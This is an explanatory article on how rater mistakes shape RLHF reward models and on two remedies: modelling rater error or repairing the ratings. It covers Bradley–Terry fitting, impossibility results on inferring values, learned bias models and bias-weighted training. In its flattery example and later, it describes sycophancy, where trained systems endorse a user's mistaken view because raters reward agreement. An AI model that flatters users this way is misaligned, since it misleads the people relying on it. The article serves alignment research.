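# Rater error in training AI from human feedback: modeling the rater or repairing the ratings

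## Why learning values from ratings needs an account of human error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters, who may be paid contractors or users clicking an approval button, indicate what they prefer. An algorithm turns these judgments into a numerical score, and further training adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher. Developers use RLHF when people can recognize a good output, such as a clear summary or a tactful reply, but nobody can write down a formula for one.

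Raters make mistakes, and a system trained on their ratings learns from those mistakes too. Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy. One gives the learning algorithm an explicit account of how raters err, so that it can correct for the errors. The other changes the ratings or the training data to reduce the number of errors. Both face the old difficulty that a rating records what someone chose, which doesn't by itself show whether they chose well.

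### Comparisons, a reward model, and training against it

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form while training simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict these picks. The system then trained by trial and error to earn a high predicted reward, and its new behavior supplied the next clips to compare. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

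Substituting a reward model for the human raters makes the method affordable, but it also means that any mistake the model learned from the raters keeps shaping the system long after they have stopped rating.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied feedback training to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model on about 31,000 further prompts using only the reward model's scores. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to "the stated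 preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and they did not equate those preferences with human values.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, as it can for many mathematics problems. When a program does the checking, there is no rater error. Developers still rely on human ratings, and on models trained on them, when the goal is hard to put in a formula, which is also when a rater's mistake is hardest to prove.

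### The formula that links choices to values

A reward model needs a rule connecting how good an answer is with how often people pick it. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write v(A) for the value a rater places on answer A. The probability that the rater picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = exp(β·v(A)) / [exp(β·v(A)) + exp(β·v(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β·(v(A) − v(B)))]

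The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the rater picks the option they value more. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random. When two answers differ in value by 1, a rater with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. As β grows without limit, the error rate approaches zero. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula covers many other signals a robot might learn from, including a person pushing its arm aside or switching it off. They also gave a reason for using it. If all we know about a person is that their choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best available, the formula is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. A wider margin means a lower β.

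Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The ratings don't determine β either, because the formula uses only the product of β and the value gap. A careful rater with a weak preference can therefore produce the same data as a careless rater with a strong one. Standard practice drops β from the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. This doesn't affect how two answers are ranked, because any positive β gives the same order.

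If 70% of raters pick answer A over answer B, which is worse, the fitted gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in A's favor. The 30% who picked B do no lasting damage because their mistakes have no shared direction across the data set, and such random errors tend to cancel as ratings accumulate.

The formula thus contains an error model, meaning an assumption, stated or implied, about how ratings depart from what raters value or from the truth. It assumes that mistakes get rarer as the gap widens and that a rater is never more likely to pick the worse option than the better one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random however wide the gap, because people slip up even on easy comparisons. A 70% vote for A then implies a gap of 0.96, a little more than before, because some of the votes for B are attributed to random answers.

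### When the errors lean the same way

Now suppose B contains a factual mistake but agrees with an opinion the user has voiced, and raters like agreement. If 60% of them pick B, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favor of B, the worse answer. Such ratings are one cause of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to endorse a user's view even when that view is wrong.

More ratings make the estimate more precise but do not correct it. With 100 ratings, a 95% confidence interval for A's advantage runs from about −0.81 to −0.01, which barely rules out a tie. With 10,000, it runs from −0.45 to −0.37. The error persists because it is systematic, meaning that the mistakes lean the same way and do not average out as random errors would. The 10% allowance for inattention makes the estimate slightly worse, moving it from −0.41 to −0.45, because if some votes are noise, the real preference for B must be stronger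 than the votes suggest.

Training against the reward model then enlarges the error. Developers usually train the system to get high reward while staying close to its starting point, and the optimization strength, κ, sets how hard training pushes toward reward. (Some papers call this number β as well.) In the standard setup, ideal training multiplies the system's original odds of giving B over A by exp(κ × gap). If the odds start out even, the trained system gives B 60% of the time at κ = 1, which matches the raters. It gives B 88% of the time at κ = 5 and 98% at κ = 10.

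We can't estimate the bias from the ratings alone and subtract it, because the ratings determine only the sum of the bias and the difference in value. If b is the raters' shared bias toward A, on the same scale as value, the log-odds of picking A are v(A) − v(B) + b (with β set to 1). In this data, that sum is −0.41.

| Value gap, A minus B | Shared bias toward A | What the 60% vote for B would mean |
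|---|---|---|
| +0.85 | −1.26 | A is clearly better, and a strong bias reverses the vote |
| 0 | −0.41 | The answers are equally good, and raters lean slightly to B |
| −0.41 | 0 | B is better, and raters are unbiased |
| −0.85 | +0.44 | B is much better, and a bias toward A hides part of its lead |

All the rows predict the same votes, however many raters there are. An algorithm that uses the plain Bradley–Terry formula picks the row with zero bias because the formula assumes raters have none.

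Comparing more pairs of answers does not solve the problem. With thousands of pairs, an analyst could measure quite precisely how much extra support an answer gains by agreeing with the user. But raters might value some agreement for its own sake, as a form of courtesy. The measured weight on agreement would then be part value and part bias, and the analyst could not tell from the votes how large each part is.

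Raters can agree and still be wrong. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper on training models to write summaries, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair of summaries, that rate would mean 83% picked one summary and 17% picked the other. The rate would be the same whether the 83% were right or wrong. Testing the trained model on the same pool of raters also can't show whether the raters are right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, warns that such a test shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgments, but leaves open whether those judgments capture what anyone cares about.

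### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the first author of the 2017 paper on feedback training, constructed a problem to show that more and broader data would not remove the difficulty. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, republished his post in 2018 in a series on value learning. In his problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of what that person wants, even an approximate one. He named this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes all the practical obstacles, and he judged it wide open.

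His argument depends on the learner's purpose. If the goal is to act as the person would, the learner can look up the entry in the table and copy it. But people want AI to make better decisions than the available experts, so it has to leave out the mistakes in human behavior and keep the rest. That requires a model of which parts are mistakes, and he writes that this error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair."

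Ordinary machine learning doesn't correct for rater error, because it trains a model to predict accurately, and an accurate model of a person predicts their mistakes too. If 60% of raters vote for the flattering answer, a reward model that predicts 60% is exactly right by the measure used to train it. A higher score on held-out ratings would be a sign that the model had learned the raters' bias more accurately.

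A reader of the post gave an example in which someone must say whether some far-off digit of pi is even, and will lose a foot for a wrong answer. The person guesses wrong. A learner that assumes people always choose well would infer that this person, when asked about mathematics, wants to lose a foot. A learner that accounts for how much arithmetic people can do in their heads would not. The two learners draw different inferences from the same behavior because they start with different assumptions about human limits.

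Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow settings where people act more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He contrasted these with designing a city or running a company. Rating tasks fall all along that range. Almost everyone will agree on what counts as a mistake when two summaries differ in whether they get a date right, but it may be unclear what an error would be when they differ in tone or emphasis. Christiano thought that advances in cognitive science might not settle what counts as an error, and were more likely to show that the question had never been well defined.

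### Why simplicity does not pick out the right account

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined whether this approach would work for inferring an agent's preferences from its behavior, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by two parts. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A planner p turns any reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behavior π when p(R) = π. The opening theorem, which is almost trivial, is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. Observation alone therefore can't rule out any values. They note,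 using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, that whatever an AI then does, some reward function it has no grounds to exclude would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

The surprising part is what happens when one prefers simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and construct three absurd accounts that fit perfectly:

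- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and outputs the observed behavior.
- The person wants exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for whatever action they take and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates everything they do. The reward is −1 for the action taken and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the lowest reward every time.

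Any compatible pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior. These three contain only that and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length. A sensible account has to include much more. Consider anchoring, the bias by which irrelevant numbers sway people's estimates. In one experiment, digits from people's own social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates values from error has to specify how large that effect is, for which goods and in which people, and do the same for every other bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account must be longer, but they label this a conjecture and do not prove it.

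A fourth rival, which needs no conjecture, reverses the sign of both parts of the sensible pair, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and pursues it backwards. For example, if the sensible account is that raters value accuracy and are sometimes misled by flattery, the reversed account is that they value inaccuracy, usually fail in trying to get it, and succeed when they are flattered. Both accounts imply the same behavior, and their programs are almost the same length, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

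People who train reward models routinely use a softened version of the absurd assumption that raters never err. Plain Bradley–Terry fitting treats whatever most raters pick as what they value and attributes the minority's choices to noise. Nobody would adopt the opposite assumption, that raters always choose against their values.

The result depends on the choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is very short. Rohin Shah, introducing Stuart Armstrong's post on the subject in the 2018 series, added that the proof applies specifically to program length. He considered it only suggestive about the milder simplicity penalties that machine learning uses in practice.

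Commenters under that post raised the more basic objection that we have many natural assumptions besides simplicity. One of them had picked up a knife that morning and could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself, and he made the sandwich. A single case like this seems enough to reject the theory that he hates everything he does. Armstrong replied that any particular bad theory is easy to reject, but that a vast number of others are simpler than the truth, and ruling out enough of them means supplying, piece by piece, the description of human values one set out to learn. Neither side proved its case. The commenter sketched a scoring rule with positive and negative examples, and Armstrong doubted that it would work once spelled out.

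They did agree that learning values requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions": beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, which observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share many of them, since we often agree when we judge one another's mistakes. A poker hand in the paper's appendix shows why such assumptions are needed. Alice holds a very strong hand, Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Looking inside Alice's head could tell them apart, but only if one already knew which parts of her reasoning represented the cards and which represented Bob.

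The same difficulty arises in a setting much closer to an AI assistant and its user. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a person who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the person mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. The person experiences a 70% success rate, and so behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option actually succeeds 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that with a fixed distortion of this kind, no method that uses only the picks can reliably do better than chance at telling the two apart, however long the observer watches.

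They also found a partial solution, in which the observer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a person with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps choosing it. The test requires that the biased person already be confident in the option, and it can fail when the distortion is fixed and does not depend on belief. When the test works, it is because the observer caused the failures and so knows about them, which is information the person's choices don't contain.

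### Modeling the rater or repairing the signal

In the earlier example, the learner has to estimate v(A) − v(B) but observes v(A) − v(B) + b. It can account for b by modeling the rater, or the ratings can be repaired to reduce b.

Modeling the rater means keeping the ratings as they are and correcting for error while learning from them. A designer might assume that raters are less reliable on long answers, or estimate each rater's habits from items with reference labels, which are answers treated as correct. This approach uses all the ratings and can draw on what psychologists know about bias, but the correction is only as good as the assumption behind it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred values, although its experiments gave more encouraging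 results.

Repairing the signal means changing how people produce ratings or how developers combine them, or adding training data, so that less error reaches the AI. A developer might show raters the sources behind an answer or an AI-written critique of it, collect several ratings per answer, or add synthetic examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the truth. The learner can then keep its simple formula for inferring values from ratings.

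Neither approach should treat every difference between raters as an error. Raters who disagree about how blunt an answer should be may value different things, and a method that removes this kind of disagreement overrides some raters' values.

The best argument for repair came from a reader replying under Christiano's post. The reader agreed that modeling every human mistake looks about as hard as modeling all of human values, so that starting with mistakes doesn't reduce the complexity, but denied that this makes an error model indispensable. The reader proposed giving people progressively more information about the outcomes of their actions and more time to think, including about which information deserves attention. The AI would learn from how their judgments change and generalize toward what they would conclude with unlimited information and time. Under this proposal, nobody has to list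 people's biases, because people correct their own mistakes as they go.

Improving the conditions under which raters judge requires weaker assumptions than modeling their errors. To subtract bias, a designer has to know its size and direction for each kind of answer, whereas a designer who gives raters a source document and an extra ten minutes only has to believe that judgments made that way are better on the whole. Most people already believe this, and act on it when they appeal a court ruling or ask for a second medical opinion. Comparing hurried and careful judgments also provides a way to identify mistakes, which Christiano said prediction could not do. If the two differ, and the careful ones deserve more trust, then the difference is evidence that some of the hurried ones are mistaken.

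The assumption is weaker, but it is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and the ratings cannot confirm it. In the earlier example, hurried raters gave the flattering answer 60% of their votes, a gap of −0.41. If 65% of raters with sources in hand choose the accurate answer instead, the gap becomes +0.62, so the extra care changed it by 1.03. But if the true gap is 0.85, a bias of 0.23 remains, and it cannot be detected from either set of ratings.

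There is some evidence that deliberation brings judgments together. In the summarization work, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Agreement would also rise if the most confident person had persuaded everyone else.

The reader was unsure whether the end point of such a process would be a reasonable account of what someone wants, and a person may not have a single end point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants gave differing answers to a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. Some participants changed their minds after the experimenters argued that one of the answers was the rational one. They had more information and more time than before, but they had also just heard which answer the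 experimenters favored.

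## Learning a model of human error, and what happens when it is wrong

A designer who wants to model the rater must either assume an error model or learn one from data. Most research on this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which studies how to infer what someone wants from what they do. The people in these experiments are mostly simulated, and they cross mazes or drive cars rather than rate text, but the inference has the same form as in a reward model.

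### What a wrong model looks like

In a post included in the Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans collected cases in which a learner misjudges what a person knows or plans. When someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Similarly, when a rater approves an answer containing an invented citation, a learner that assumes the rater checked it will infer that the rater likes invented citations.

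In one numerical example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and each day she either works or relaxes. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never. Instead, she puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed rationality plus random noise assigned a very high probability to the task not being worth the effort to her. When she finally did it, the learner attributed the whole episode to noise, and its estimate returned to about where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is immediate, never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

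Accurate prediction does not protect against such mistakes. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time. The true theory could be 100% accurate, but a small error in describing the plan might bring it below 99%, and a learner that selects theories only by predictive accuracy would then choose the wrong one. One could object that the true theory should also predict finer details, such as how the person goes about the task. Steinhardt and Evans thought this reasonable but pointed to language modeling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence had predicted words better than models built on grammatical trees, despite the linguistic arguments for trees.

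### Learning the error model from behavior

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the error model. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. Myopic people saw only nearby rewards. Overconfident people underestimated the risk of slipping, and underconfident people overestimated it. Two more types discounted hyperbolically. The naive type gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, while the sophisticated type foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it. An unbiased planner brought the number of types to six, and each also had a noisy version, making twelve simulated people.

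The network took a map and a set of rewards as input and gave the probability of each move. The researchers first adjusted the network's weights until its moves matched a person's behavior, which made it a model of how that person plans. They then froze the weights and searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the person did.

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means that this could not work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in every grid. That assumption doesn't rule out the explanation in which every value is reversed, so they added one of two others. In one version, the learner knew the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In the other, it knew none, but the researchers assumed that people plan nearly optimally, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then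 adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the biased behavior.

To score each method, they planned the best route for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

| Source of the error model | Average score over the twelve simulated people |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy planning | 79.7% |
| Learn from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
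| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near-optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row supports the warning about prediction. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, the version with no near-optimal start predicted 72% of the unbiased planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version with one, even though the first version had inferred nearly useless rewards.

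Learning the biases helped less than the table suggests, because the network was an imprecise planner. For an unbiased person, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact algorithm also beat them on all five biased types without noise, even though it assumed no bias. But when an unbiased person's moves were noisy, it recovered only 9%. Shah and colleagues suggested that assuming perfect planning can do well here because a person who eventually reaches the best square has shown the learner where it is, which is nearly all the learner needs. Assuming no bias is riskier with ratings, since a biased rater may never pick the better answer.

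They concluded that the idea would need better trainable planners. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a planner. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method scored close to the maximum for every type of person and always matched or beat the older known-rewards method. It also worked on behavior that no theory of planning would cover. In one simulated robotics task, the demonstrator reached toward the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards.

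In their tests, systematic errors were easier to correct than random ones when the network had known rewards to learn from, which is the reverse of the usual ranking. When a demonstrator always aimed at a point offset from the goal, the network could learn the offset and undo it, but random moves permanently destroyed information.

The method needs many tasks with known rewards, and people must err in the same way when it is used as they did in training. For ratings, the known rewards would be reference labels, which exist for dates and sums but hardly at all for tact. It is unclear whether a correction learned on dates and sums would also work for tact. Researchers also cannot simply ask people what they value and treat the replies as known rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out, in the work described next, that researchers who misjudge how bias affects those replies "would remain deluded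 about the subjects' true preferences."

Some biases are also harder to detect than others. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a 2025 paper on people who overlook parts of a scene, found that a simulated driver's tendency to ignore traffic cones was easier to infer than one to ignore parked cars. The paper attributes this to drivers' strong reasons to notice parked cars, which outweigh the bias in most of what they do.

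### Mistakes can be informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a learner could find out if it already had the right error model. They found that perfectly rational people often weren't the easiest to learn from, contrary to what they had expected.

Suppose one option is worth θ to a person, where θ is 1, 2 or 3, and the other option is worth nothing. A perfectly rational person takes the first option every time, which shows that it is better but not by how much. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on θ. A learner that knows β can therefore work out θ from how often the person chooses the worse option.

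Systematic errors can be informative too. Suppose a person chooses between 1 unit of reward today and θ units tomorrow, where θ is either 1.5 or 3, and would, on reflection, care about both days equally. A rational person waits in both cases, so the choice doesn't reveal θ. A short-sighted person who counts tomorrow's reward at half its worth waits if θ is 3, but takes the 1 unit today if θ is 1.5, because half of 1.5 is 0.75. A learner that accounts for the halving can therefore infer θ from a single choice. If the learner instead assumes the person is rational and the person takes the 1 unit, it infers that tomorrow's reward is worth less than 1 to them, when it is worth 1.5.

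Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from rationality in small random decision problems. Seven of the eight, at some strength, made behavior more informative than rational behavior. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever weight they gave to speed, while a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake. Watching the short-sighted driver removed half of the learner's uncertainty about which of four weights was correct, compared with less than 1% for the far-sighted driver.

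All of this depends on knowing the bias. A learner that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the person's behavior and kept its initial beliefs. An approximate error model often did much better. In many cases it could have the strength of the bias wrong as long as it had the right type, and a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness still beat one that assumed noise. This is probably the most useful result for anyone modeling raters, who may know that raters like agreement without knowing how much. However, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues against setting the reliability of ratings by situation alone, since that also discounts raters who avoided the bias.

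### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

No model of human error will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

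Their negative result covers settings where a person chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data set, any assumed model and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, and who would most likely have produced exactly this data, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value. The proof constructs a person who behaves as the model assumes except for a strong pull toward the actions in the data set. Each pull covers so narrow a range that the overall divergence stays tiny, but the data contain only those actions. The paper describes the case as contrived, and real people are unlikely to be biased in exactly the places a researcher happens to sample.

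Their positive result bounds the error:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

It has two conditions. First, a single set of reward parameters must best explain the data under the true model of the person. Second, both the person's behavior and the assumed model must be strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least the amount c. Intuitively, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising that reward further must never make them prefer vanilla again. Even a small maze can violate this condition. In the paper's example, going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

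In one experiment, ten people played a spacecraft-landing game and tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play toward an imitation of these people, the error in the inferred landing site fell, and they saw no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the inferred site. They still warned that relying on the bound when its conditions failed could give catastrophically bad results without the user knowing it.

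### Whether ratings of AI text meet the conditions

Ratings of AI text only partly meet the conditions. The negative theorem does not apply as stated, since a rater choosing between two answers has only two possible actions. The Bradley–Terry curve has the required shape, but it flattens as the value gap grows, so c approaches zero when raters are nearly unanimous. A single comparison also gives no information about other answers, so the condition can hold only on average over a varied set of pairs. Holding on average is enough for the proof if the parameters are the values of the answers, but not if they are the weights of a neural reward model, because many settings of the weights give the same scores.

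The condition that one set of values fits best is also doubtful. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities stand out in different comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. The survey also cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a group of raters who differ, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

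Even when the conditions hold, the bound may guarantee very little. In the earlier example of a flattering answer, one possibility was that the accurate answer is better by 0.85 but a shared bias of −1.26 reverses the vote. This bias passes the test of shape because it only shifts the curve sideways. Unbiased raters with these values would choose the accurate answer 70% of the time, while the actual raters choose it 40% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.19. If value gaps lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.086, and the inferred gap can be wrong by as much as 2.1 without violating the bound. The actual error is 1.26, which is well within the bound but large enough to rank the worse answer higher.

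Calculating the 0.19 also required knowing the true gap. Hong and colleagues could measure the divergence in their experiments because they had set the rewards themselves. A designer who has only ratings can't tell whether the error model is close enough for the bound to be reassuring.

### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived exact conditions for how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the inferred rewards become wrong. They doubt that anyone will remove all such departures outside very narrow domains. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, the pair showed earlier that a learner that assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed to identify the best behavior only if people take the best action more often than any other. With two answers, the majority must therefore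 choose the better one. The 60% vote for flattery does not meet this condition, regardless of its size in KL divergence.

Some errors in the model matter much less. A wrong β leaves the ranking of two answers unchanged. It also does little harm when a person acts over many steps, because it only rescales the inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) drops the assumption that the curve from value gaps to vote shares has the Bradley–Terry shape, so a designer can also be wrong about the form of the noise and still recover a usable ranking. Neither result helps with flattery, which changes the score itself.

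*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a learner can infer from weaker assumptions about people who are still finding out what they like. If the learner assumes only that a person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks toward zero, it can identify the best option by copying the person's latest choice. However, the paper proves that the learner cannot reliably learn how much better that option is. To learn this in the simplest setting, it must also assume that the person's own estimates converge on the truth and that their choices follow the noisy-rational formula. Both assumptions suit someone who experiences the results of each choice, but raters often never find out whether the answer they approved was correct.

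*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the error model with a limit on how much value each person's mistakes lose. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. With enough varied demonstrators, it can recover the right set of rewards even if nobody behaves optimally, in cases where methods based on noise or rankings retain a fixed error. However, the limits have to be true. If a designer assumes that raters lose at most 0.6 on average when choosing between the accurate and the flattering answer, and 60% chose flattery, then the accurate answer can be better by at most 1.0 or worse by at most 1.5. The designer can't tell from the vote which answer is better. A stricter limit of 0.3 narrows the range to between 0.5 better and 0.75 worse, which excludes the true value of 0.85.

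Comparing raters with one another supplies some of the missing information. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a bias correction for preference training, splits each rater's bias into the group's average and that rater's deviation from it. The paper proves that a reward based only on the prompt and answer cannot reproduce the deviations, because they depend on who is rating. However, a learner can still mistake the average bias for reward. For example, it could discover that some raters like flattery more than others do, but still take the liking they all share as a sign that they value flattery.

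## Giving less weight to ratings that look biased

A learner that can't measure a shared bias might still identify the ratings that the bias affected and give them less weight. The rationality parameter β makes this possible because it can vary from one rating to another. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (May 2026), Horter, Markham, Trigoni and Booth use a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, a predictable flaw in people's reasoning. They then lower β for the choices that look biased.

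Their opening example is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If raters make the same mistake when comparing two AI answers, the reward model learns to favor answers that contain the fallacy.

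### Turning a bias score into a weight

The language model, acting as a judge, looks at the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. It returns a score D between 0 and 1 for how likely the choice is to reflect a bias, and the score sets β:

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k·(θ − D))]

β is 0.5 when D equals the threshold θ, and k controls how steeply β falls as D passes θ. In their larger experiment, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40. A score of 0.30 gives β = 0.95 and a score of 0.50 gives β = 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch. They train the reward model in the usual way, except that each rating's β multiplies the difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer, so a rating with β near zero barely affects the fitted rewards.

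Two raters who see the same pair can get different weights, because the score depends on what they chose. Someone with statistical training who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high β, even though most people get it wrong. Conversely, a doctor can make a biased judgment about a case with no obvious trap, for instance by noticing asthma on the patient's chart and overlooking signs of heart failure.

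Letting β depend on which answer the rater chooses changes what β means. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a low β describes a rater who chooses at random, but people facing the Linda problem choose the wrong answer fairly reliably. The formula also no longer gives proper probabilities. If the value gap is 1, and β is 0.95 for choosing the better answer and 0.05 for choosing the worse, the two choices get probabilities of 72% and 49%, which add up to more than 100%. β is better thought of here as a weight for how far to trust a rating than as a description of how the rater decides.

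### Four ratings of one pair

Suppose four people rate the same pair of answers. Three choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound one. Write g for the reward of the sound answer minus the reward of the biased one, β₁ for the weight on the sound rating, and β₂ for the weight on each biased rating. Training looks for the g that minimizes

loss = ln[1 + exp(−β₁·g)] + 3·ln[1 + exp(β₂·g)]

This curve has a single lowest point when both weights are above zero, and its slope at g = 0 is (3β₂ − β₁)/2. If this slope is negative, the lowest point lies to the right of zero and the reward model ranks the sound answer higher. That happens only when β₁ is more than three times β₂.

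| Weight on the sound rating | Weight on each biased rating | Fitted gap in favor of the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | +2.52 |

Lowering β equally for everyone makes things worse, for the same reason that allowing for random answers did in the flattery example. With five biased ratings to one sound one, the sound rating would need more than five times the weight of each biased one to put the right answer on top, so trusting it twice as much is not enough. In the flattery example, where 60% of raters chose flattery, each sound rating would need more than 1.5 times the weight of a biased one.

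How easily the judge can produce such a factor depends on where its scores fall. With k = 30 and θ = 0.40, scores of 0.10 for the sound choice and 0.20 for the biased one leave both weights close to 1, and the majority wins. Scores of 0.56 and 0.60 are closer together, but their weights differ by a factor of 3.3, which is enough to overturn a three-to-one vote. Both of those weights are below 0.01, however, so the pair has very little effect on the model's training.

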